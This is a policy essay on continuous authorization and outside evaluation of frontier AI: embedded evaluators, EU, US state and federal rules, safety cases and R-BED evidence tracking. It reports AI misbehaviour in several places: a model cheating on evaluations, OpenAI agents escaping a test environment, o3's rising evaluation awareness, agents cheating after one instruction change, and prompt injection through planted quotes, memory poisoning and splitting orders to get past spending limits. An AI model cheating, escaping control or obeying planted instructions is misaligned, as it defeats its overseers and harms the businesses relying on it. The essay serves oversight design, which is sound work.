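In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues argued that evaluators should work inside AI companies continuously. Findings about monitoring go out of date as developers change their agents' tools and permissions. Resident evaluators could examine these changes as they happened and check whether earlier fixes still worked. After an incident, they would already know the systems and have the necessary agreements in place. At OpenAI, evaluators did not reach an agreement until July 29, more than two weeks after the end of the period they were investigating.

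Access during training could also reveal behavior that is hard to see in the finished model. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3, in which the model's mentions of being evaluated rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent during one stage of training. A test of the final model would miss this increase if later training had taught the model to stop mentioning evaluation.

The proposal covers at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluators would have the same access as employees doing similar work. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their evidence and any recommendations the developer had not yet carried out. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. It would also have to publish its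 own response.

A named senior employee would be responsible for that response, and evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to the board. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for cases where the board failed to act. Evaluators would supply evidence to the people who can stop a model from running, but they would not have that power themselves, so they would not be authorizing officials.

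Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", including desks and company laptops. Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea. These promises leave room for very different arrangements. A team with desks and laptops might still be able to see only the monitoring system, or need permission to publish.

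### Cost and confidentiality

Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the costs, but they do not estimate the cost of a permanent team. In the OpenAI investigation, METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in six days. A similar investigation every quarter would use about $1.6 million worth of computing a year at a single company, not counting salaries. Routine work would probably need less computing than investigating an incident involving hundreds of agents, but it would need staff all year.

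Finding those people may be harder than paying for them. Few organizations can do this work, and staff who move into a developer's office have less time for other research and for testing models before release. The developer also has to give up some of its engineers' time. This may still be a small burden compared with an incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face hack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

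Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for developers. Evaluators who sit among employees will overhear things outside their assignment, and what they learn could help a competitor. Developers can limit this risk with company-owned computers, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival. But a company that escorts evaluators everywhere and controls their notes could prevent them from following up an unexpected finding.

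Written findings also create a legal risk. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues mention that a clause letting developers block publication might encourage participation. Such a clause would also defeat much of the purpose of the assessments, because developers would be most likely to block the worst findings.

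### Resident inspectors and independence

Other industries already have permanent on-site inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each US nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps examiners at the largest banks it supervises, those with assets over $500 billion.

An inspector who spends years at one site learns how it really works, but may also come to see problems as its staff do, or hope for a job there. Regulators have rules against this, such as making some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators. They also suggest rotating evaluators between companies or, where there are too few to rotate, having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Rotation would sacrifice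 some of the knowledge that makes a resident evaluator useful.

Regulators take the danger seriously enough to have these rules, but that doesn't show that the rules work. Charnock and colleagues cite no evidence on whether resident inspectors stay independent. A useful study would compare residents' findings with those of visiting inspectors at the same sites, and check whether residents report fewer problems the longer they stay.

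The comparison is also limited because nuclear and bank inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to be on site. AI evaluators need the developer's invitation, and a developer that dislikes their report may not invite them back.

METR acknowledged this pressure. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that it worried its investigation might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. METR said these considerations had affected its judgments while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI had the right to remove almost any non-public information, but METR reported that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

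The evaluators had spent only six days at OpenAI, so this pressure came more from their need for future access than from familiarity with the staff. Rotation and waiting periods would not remove it. Anthropic's policy addresses it more directly by ruling out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. A long-term agreement that the developer could not end because of the evaluators' findings would be a stronger protection.

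## 2025 and 2026: what laws and government agreements require

The evaluators who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI were there by invitation. A law could instead give outsiders the right to examine a developer's models, require a new examination after each important change, and let a public official withdraw a model that no longer looks safe. In December 2026, the European Union's rules came closest to this. US states mainly required developers to disclose what they were doing, and the federal government relied on voluntary agreements, although Congress was considering three bills that would go much further.

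### Europe's six-month reports

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how often they must repeat the evaluation, but a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 does. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

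Under that chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe the explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how customers use the model, and a serious incident. If the developer is making the change, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the new version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

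These triggers cover much of what went wrong with models after their release. GPT-5.6 did far better on ARC-AGI-3 after OpenAI changed the software around it, and a similar jump in a dangerous ability could require a new assessment under the code, even if the weights stayed the same. The six-month rule also helps with changes that are too small to count individually. Suppose five updates each raise a model's success rate at a dangerous task by three percentage points, taking it from 10 to 25 percent. The developer might reasonably treat each update as minor, but a report covering all five should show the total increase.

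The developer still judges whether its earlier explanation holds. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues note, but the developer normally chooses them. The Commission has more power than any US regulator to check the result. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand access to a model and test it, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, nobody at the Commission has to approve a model or formally accept its risk before release.

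It is less clear whether the Act covers incidents like the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents left an internal test environment. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an internal test regardless of what the agents did during it. A counterargument is that the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers arising from "development" as well as from use. The exclusion also does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an escape fits that definition poorly. If the exclusion applies, Europe's rules on repeated assessment would not cover some cases in which an assessment at release comes too late.

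### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers must publish a report on the risks of each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. About every three months, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This is one of the few scheduled requirements that cover unreleased models.

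New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. Both states can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but New York's limit rises to $3 million after the first.

Neither state requires a model to pass a test. A developer mainly has to publish a framework describing what it plans to do and then follow it, so a vague framework commits it to less. This is a real weakness, since Stelling and colleagues found many existing frameworks vague.

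Illinois' SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". A yearly audit is too infrequent to keep up with a product that changes as often as GPT-4o did. It is better suited to checking the company's procedures, such as whether staff ran the promised tests before each update. Even if they did, the tests could have missed a problem, as OpenAI's did with sycophancy.

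### A federal window, an accord and some deadlines

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the agencies had 60 days to create the review framework, including classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to qualify. Its developer can then give federal evaluators up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

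Thirty days is the maximum, and the developer may release the model before the evaluators have finished. That is still about twice the ten business days METR had for its recent tests, so a developer that allowed the full period would give the government an unusually good opportunity to examine its model. But the review covers only one kind of danger and happens only once.

After the Hugging Face incident, the White House turned to the companies, and on September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its main elements are internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, outside audits, and a board committee to review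 progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The accord had no deadlines until a December 3 meeting between the companies and the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, and names SpaceX where Duball names xAI. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board committee meeting on compliance.

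The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they will audit against, which each company will write for itself. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit. These dates have the same weakness as OMB's count of accredited systems, because a company could meet all of them by hiring a firm, publishing a timeline and adopting weak standards.

### Whether Washington already approves releases

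Formally, the federal government cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) nevertheless says that a new bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalize what the Trump administration already does. It gives no example of a release that officials delayed or refused.

Other evidence suggests at least some officials wanted such a system. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order that would let companies release models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", the blogger stephenvantran (2026) reports. The order Trump signed four weeks later contained no such requirement. At the September meeting, Trump said the models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine them, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

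Even so, a developer may have good reason to wait for a signal from Washington. Tech Times suggests that companies that cooperate could gain credibility with federal agencies, banks and other customers that handle sensitive data. The companies also want to influence any law that Congress passes. Informal approval is therefore plausible, but it would lack nearly everything that makes an authorization to operate (ATO) useful, because no named official would have accepted the risk and there would be no written conditions to enforce if the model changed.

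### FRONTIER: private verifiers and temporary orders

FRONTIER has the longest history of the three bills. It grew out of a June discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The details below come from the July text.

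The bill would cover any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with company size. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a published framework and a yearly audit. "Very large" ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the verifier's work as an "ongoing assessment", with access to unredacted records at any time.

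The verifier would check whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This principle is sensible but very hard to apply, because current evaluations are nowhere near precise enough to distinguish a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from a 3 percent chance. If a model is likely to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3 percent, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails.

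The incentives for verifiers are better thought out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's license if the models it had verified were inadequately safeguarded. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems to the companies paying them. The firms that assessed Microsoft's cloud for FedRAMP had no comparable incentive. Verifiers might also report every conceivable problem to protect themselves, much as military authorizing officials ask for additional documents.

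The bill handles changes to a model less well. A developer would have to publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification", defined as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for a new risk assessment. Examples include adding a feature or releasing the weights. The definition could cover new tools, an advantage over rules based only on training. But it is unclear whether it would cover updates like those to GPT-4o, which OpenAI retrained and deployed in the same way as before. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

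The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also become outdated. The bill would let the department raise it but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law might not cover some of those models.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, so the two together could last 135 days. The suspension would then end automatically unless the Secretary made a new finding, whereas a federal IT system that loses its approval does not regain it automatically.

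Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. Over a year, that is up to $365 million, or about 22 percent of average annual revenue for a company that only just counts as "very large". Defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

### MONITOR and SAFE

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on private verification organizations to do the testing, as Hashim and colleagues explain in their comparison of the bills.

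The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that two Democrats and a Republican published on December 2, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against government safety standards before internal use and before release. The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. The sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" and civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

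SAFE is the only one of the three bills that would let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. It could also require a specified amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest bill but object to its timetable. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At GPT-4o's rate of five major updates a year, a model would go through seven or eight in that time.

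| Rule | What triggers a check | How often | Who checks | Who can halt or withdraw a model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | New model, material change or serious incident | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Developer and outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
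| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | New or substantially modified model; incidents | Yearly framework review; yearly audit in Illinois | Developer; in Illinois, also an auditor it hires | No specific power in California or New York | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| June 2026 order (voluntary) | New model with advanced hacking abilities | Once, for up to 30 days | Federal evaluators | Developer only | None |
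| September accord and December deadlines (voluntary) | The calendar | First steps due by December 31 and January 31; no date for finishing an audit | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Developer only | None |
| FRONTIER bill, July version | New or substantially modified model; imminent catastrophic risk | Yearly audit; ongoing assessment of the largest developers | Auditors and licensed private verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, for limited periods | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
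| MONITOR bill | Planned release | Before release | Private verifiers | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI draft | Planned internal use or release | Before each, with evaluators based in the company | Government evaluators | Secretary of Commerce | Civil penalties; liability for harm to others |

All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which is a recent change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and the July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. An industry blueprint from the same period, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would have copied the state laws into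 federal law and blocked the states from going further.

### The dispute over licensing

The idea of licensing frontier models is older than these bills. OpenAI openly supported it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In September 2025, senators proposed banning advanced AI systems from the market until the systems met safety criteria in a Department of Energy program, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

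Supporters of binding rules argue that developers have shown they should not set their own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), writing to the Senate with other advocacy groups, cited the summer's incidents and asked for mandatory government standards, independent audits, and more examination of models before internal and external use. The letter did not call for licenses, but a license is one way to enforce such standards. It would also put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model. If the government has only an emergency power, officials must discover that a model is dangerous and prove it, possibly after the harm has begun.

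One objection is that a model is the wrong thing to license. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so rules aimed at the individual model miss much of the risk. Regulating each use can be at least as burdensome, because every business that adopts a model has to comply. In the case of the retailer's refund agent, a license for the model would not cover the store-credit tool, but few people would want a federal official to approve that tool.

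A license would also require an official to decide on weak evidence. METR, for example, had no robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model cheated so much. The official could refuse every strong model, which would have serious downsides, or approve models on the developer's word. Approval seems more likely once customers are waiting, as they were for Microsoft's GCC High.

Licensing would do least to address changes after release if the approval had no expiry date or conditions, because a developer could treat the license as permission for every later version. This risk is more a reason to attach monitoring to a license, as ongoing authorization does, than a reason to reject licensing.

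A much weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill would offer less protection than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The Next Web reported that month that evaluators would not have needed a license, and that the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring a judge's agreement protects a company from arbitrary decisions, but an imminent risk is hard to establish with current tests. Anthropic said it would rewrite a provision on overriding state laws because its wording was too imprecise.

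Senate leaders were discussing a compromise in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block certain releases and let the company challenge the decision afterwards in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the tests. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, which may matter more than any of these details.

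### Who the government's testers answer to

Most of these plans give a large role to the Commerce Department, whose testing center has changed its name again, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the center, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office.

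Political control can be legitimate, because an elected government has a claim to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, as authorizing officials do for federal IT systems. But federal IT procedure keeps that decision separate from the assessment, so the official who wants a system can't also decide what the tests found. A center that reports informally to the White House lacks that protection. Its staff might play down a dangerous result from a company the president favors or exaggerate one from a company he dislikes, and outsiders would have trouble detecting either, particularly where the benchmarks are classified.

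SAFE is the most exposed to this problem because government evaluators would do the testing, and the center would set some of the limits on companies. Private verifiers would give the White House less influence over the test results. In the July version of FRONTIER, however, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the official who licenses the verifiers and alone decides whether to act on a verifier's warning. A developer could challenge an emergency order in court, but Trahan's summary lists no such remedy for a verifier whose warning the Secretary ignores.

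## A continuous authorization for models and agents: what is approved, what reopens it and who decides

A federal IT system has a standing approval that a named official can keep, narrow or withdraw as the evidence changes. None of these laws and bills clearly creates an equivalent for AI. To create one, lawmakers or companies would first have to decide what the official is approving.

### Model, configured system or release process

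Approving the model itself takes the fewest decisions, because one approval covers every customer. It suits dangers that are present wherever the model runs, such as help with making a weapon. But customers add tools, instructions and data that the developer never tested. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes such as testing one part in isolation and drawing conclusions about the whole.

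Approving each configured system avoids that mistake but requires far more decisions. If 10,000 businesses build agents on one model, they create 10,000 systems, and one update to the model affects them all. Businesses could share some of the work, just as military applications inherit controls from a common platform. Each business could rely on the developer's evidence about the model and test only its own tools and safeguards, provided the developer shared more than the published results.

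An official could also approve the developer's release process, as the Defense Department does with software pipelines. This keeps up with frequent updates and can cover models that the company uses only internally. But a respectable process can still let a bad update through, as OpenAI's did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

It seems most workable for an outside authority to approve the developer's process and examine the dangers common to all uses, while each business approves its own configured system. A retailer with a refund agent would be responsible for the agent's store-credit tool, and the developer would be responsible for whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen.

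Whoever signs also has to know what the approval covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's public argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They could not tell whether the argument covered only the model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. DeepMind had limited the argument to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

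A list of intended uses would not settle the boundary of what is approved either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Who accepts the risk

Federal procedure favors an approving official who is responsible for the mission. For systems that could do severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava instead requires an approver who is neither the business owner nor the evaluator, and evidence that doesn't come only from the team that built the system.

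Who should decide depends on who would be harmed. If an AI purchasing agent overpays for office chairs, the company loses its own money, so its finance chief can reasonably accept that risk. But if a model helps someone attack a power grid, the victims are outsiders who never agreed to the risk, and the developer's chief executive has no good claim to accept it for them. That is a strong reason to have a public official decide in such cases, despite the risk of political pressure.

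Private verifiers could still assess the evidence, but Srivastava's highest level of independence requires an outside evaluator with no commercial dependence on the outcome. A firm that hopes for the developer's next contract would struggle to meet that requirement.

A business that uses a model also needs a way to refuse an update. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that proprietary models can change without notice and outside the control of the organizations that use them. A finance chief who approved an agent in March cannot refuse the change if the developer replaces the model overnight in June. The contract would have to keep the approved version available long enough for the company to test the agent on the new one.

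### Safety cases that change with the evidence

An approver needs to know why the test results justify running the system. A safety case explains this with a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For a purchasing agent, one claim might be that it cannot pay an unapproved supplier. The evidence is a test in which a server rejected 300 such payments, and the argument is that every payment goes through that server. If someone later adds a second way to pay, the argument fails even though the test result is still true.

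DeepMind made an argument of this form about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. The reviewers challenged the first step by citing two accidents. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. These accidents show that a single change can do severe harm without stealth if it reaches an important system and the usual checks fail.

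The reviewers also wanted DeepMind to specify what behavior would invalidate the safety case. This is especially important because the safety case relies on the model lacking situational awareness, an ability that makes models more useful and that developers therefore have a commercial reason to improve.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. Cârlan and colleagues proposed a method the same year and demonstrated it on a safety case about cyberattacks. As Lee and colleagues describe the method, a partly automated system links a safety case's claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. For the purchasing agent, an indicator might be the number of payments to suppliers who aren't on the approved list. If that number rises above zero, someone has to re-examine the linked claim.

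Lee and colleagues have since proposed a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that the update went through a controlled process and can be reversed, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the indicators stay within preset limits. An audit trail records who approved the revised case.

Comparing each version only with the last one is risky because small increases in error can add up. Suppose an agent places a wrong order 1 percent of the time, and an update passes if it raises that rate by no more than half a percentage point. After six updates the rate could be 4 percent, even though every update passed. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the one the official first approved.

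Lee and colleagues did not try this pattern on a real update. Their case study applied a related pattern to an AI system that replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and a human were inconsistent 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for two humans. If those percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, the difference is less than one tender. Consistency also doesn't establish accuracy, because two reviewers who agree can both be wrong.

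Research on automated vehicles takes a similar approach. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that a vehicle's safety argument should stay valid for as long as the vehicle is in service, so a bad indicator reading should prompt a revision before the risk becomes unreasonable. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) goes further, with a method that automatically recalculates confidence in each claim from operating data.

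Automatic updating suits frequent, visible failures better than rare disasters. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each month has a 99.9 percent chance of going a year without one. At ten times the monthly risk, the chance is still 98.8 percent. A quiet year therefore does little to distinguish the two levels of risk, and a method that steadily raised confidence in the system with each quiet month could mislead the official.

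An up-to-date safety case also has more everyday uses. UK AISI gives the example of someone posting a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, on social media. The team responding could check whether the safety case had already allowed for such an attack or whether the safeguards need work.

### R-BED and evidence that expires

Srivastava's R-BED specification concentrates on the evidence. Each evidence record lists the claim it supports, the exact configuration and conditions of the test, the date, the owner and the remaining uncertainty. It also lists a review date, an optional expiry date and the components the evidence depends on. An approval cannot outlast the earliest expiry date of the evidence it relies on. By default, approvals last at most 90 days where monitoring needs are greatest and at most a year where they are least, compared with the usual three years for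 a federal IT system.

When a component changes, the effect on each record depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on that component:

| Size of the change | If the component is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Minor | The team reruns the test | A person checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing changes |
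| Major | The evidence no longer counts | The team reruns the test | A person checks that the evidence still holds |

Evidence that needs a retest can still support the existing approval until a deadline, but it cannot justify giving the agent more authority. The system cannot be fully deployed while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, including when the evidence is missing.

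In Srivastava's invented refund example, a planted note led the agent to attempt an over-limit refund in 3 of 20 tests. Testers then forced 25 over-limit attempts. None went through, but the upper limit on the failure rate was still 13.7 percent, above the 10 percent set in advance, so the claim stayed unresolved. After the company added an independent server check, none of another 60 attempts went through, and the upper limit fell to 6 percent. The agent could then handle 5 percent of tickets for 30 days. Wider use had to wait because nobody had evidence of how it performed in realistic conditions. The 5 percent cap only limits how many customers a failure could reach, so R-BED also requires a tested control outside the model that blocks the harm itself.

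R-BED is untested. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about whether it works, including whether reviewers would agree on the status of the same evidence and whether teams would have the resources to keep the records, but nobody has run the proposed studies. The public software lacks the part that tracks expiry and dependencies. Srivastava also acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

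### Which changes are material

The "patch" row is the least convincing part of R-BED's table. In the refund example, a patch to the agent's instructions affects none of the evidence. But the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect on a language model. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence in the instructions made agents far more likely to cheat.

NIST is now taking this more seriously. It is writing "overlays", which select controls from the federal catalog and adapt them to a particular technology or setting, according to its *COSAiS Use Cases*. *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, warns that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior". Organizations would therefore analyze how a change affects the model's behavior as well as security. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens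 job applicants, but the warning seems at least as relevant to agents.

NIST plans to write control overlays for both single agents and groups of agents working together, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft for either as of October 20, 2026. (NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".) In its January plan, NIST put the agent volume last and expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The overlays will focus on protecting information and users, so they may not help an official judge whether an agent does its job well.

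Until then, approvers need their own definition of a material change. They could list types of change in advance, as FedRAMP does for cloud services. A list is predictable, but it misses small edits with large effects. They could instead rerun a fixed set of tests after every change and call the change material if the results move by more than an agreed amount. This catches some unexpected effects, but only in behavior the tests cover, and detecting small shifts takes thousands of trials.

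Using both fixed triggers and test results would be safer than relying on either alone. New tools, permissions, memory or model versions would always reopen the approval. Smaller edits would reopen it if test results changed, or once a set number of edits had accumulated since the last full assessment. A limit of ten might be reasonable for an agent that spends money, but there is no evidence yet for any specific number.

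### A purchasing agent with four changes

Suppose a company approves a purchasing agent in March. The agent reads staff requests, compares quotes and places orders of up to $5,000 with suppliers on an approved list. A server outside the model enforces both limits, and managers review unusual orders. Before approving the agent, the company ran 300 trial purchases, tried 300 times to get forbidden orders past the server, planted hidden instructions in 60 supplier quotes, and held a drill in which managers had to spot bad orders. It also relied on the developer's evaluation of the model's dangerous capabilities.

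In September, the company wants to update the model, add a payment tool, let the agent remember earlier work, and give it ten times as much compute per task.

| Change | Evidence that survives | What the company must redo or add |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Server tests | Trial purchases, hidden-instruction tests and the managers' drill; obtain the developer's new evaluation |
| Payment tool | Server tests for orders; trial purchases, after a spot check | Hidden-instruction tests aimed at payments; a new server check on who gets paid and how much |
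| Persistent memory | Server tests | Trial purchases and hidden-instruction tests across many sessions; a test of whether staff can find and delete a bad entry |
| Ten times the computing | Server tests of single orders | All tests of the agent's behavior, at the new budget; a server limit on total spending; evidence from the developer at a similar budget |

The server tests remain valid after the model update for the same reason as the test of the retailer's $200 refund limit. The managers' drill is no longer valid, because a new model may write more convincing reasons for a bad purchase.

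The payment tool makes the agent's mistakes more serious, because a manager can often cancel an order but may not get a payment back. R-BED classifies an agent's actions by how reversible they are and lets the company set the class at which a person must approve an action. Its dependency records are less helpful here, because no record from March can list a tool that did not exist then. Srivastava calls for a reassessment whenever an agent gains authority, which should cover the new tool, but someone would still have to work out which evidence the tool affects.

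Memory lets an attack take effect long after the agent reads it. A supplier could put a false bank account number in a quote in October, and the agent could store it and use it for a payment in December. A test confined to one session would miss this. The memory changes every working day, so the company cannot treat each new entry as a material change. It could instead approve rules for what the agent may store, from which sources and for how long, then test whether the agent follows them.

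The larger computing budget is the easiest change to overlook because nobody has edited the model or its tools, but it gives the agent more chances to find a way around a limit. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, 20 attempts succeed about 2 percent of the time and 200 attempts about 18 percent. The agent might also learn to split a forbidden $20,000 purchase into four permitted orders of $5,000. The server would approve all four, as it did in the tests. Any claim that the model cannot do something needs new evidence at the larger budget.

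The company should test the final combination even if each change passes alone, because the false bank account is dangerous only when the agent has both memory and a way to pay. Introducing the changes one at a time would mean testing four configurations instead of one, but it would make the cause of a new problem much easier to find. Once the updated model has passed its own retests, the company could run it under the March permissions, with the payment tool off, while testing continues.

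### Narrowing or withdrawing an approval

R-BED allows five decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate (fix the problem and retest) and stop. By default, a completed harm of the most serious kind, or the failure of the only safeguard against such a harm, stops the system until someone has reviewed it.

Restrictions will probably be more useful than shutdowns, since an official who can only shut a system down may hesitate too long. The company could remove the payment tool, lower the $5,000 limit, have managers approve every order or return to the previous model. It can return to the previous model only if that version still exists and the evidence for its approval has not expired.

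To stop the agent, the company also needs another way to buy things. In March, staff could easily go back to placing orders by hand, but two years later there may be nobody who knows how. A yearly drill with the agent switched off would show whether the company can still withdraw the approval in practice.

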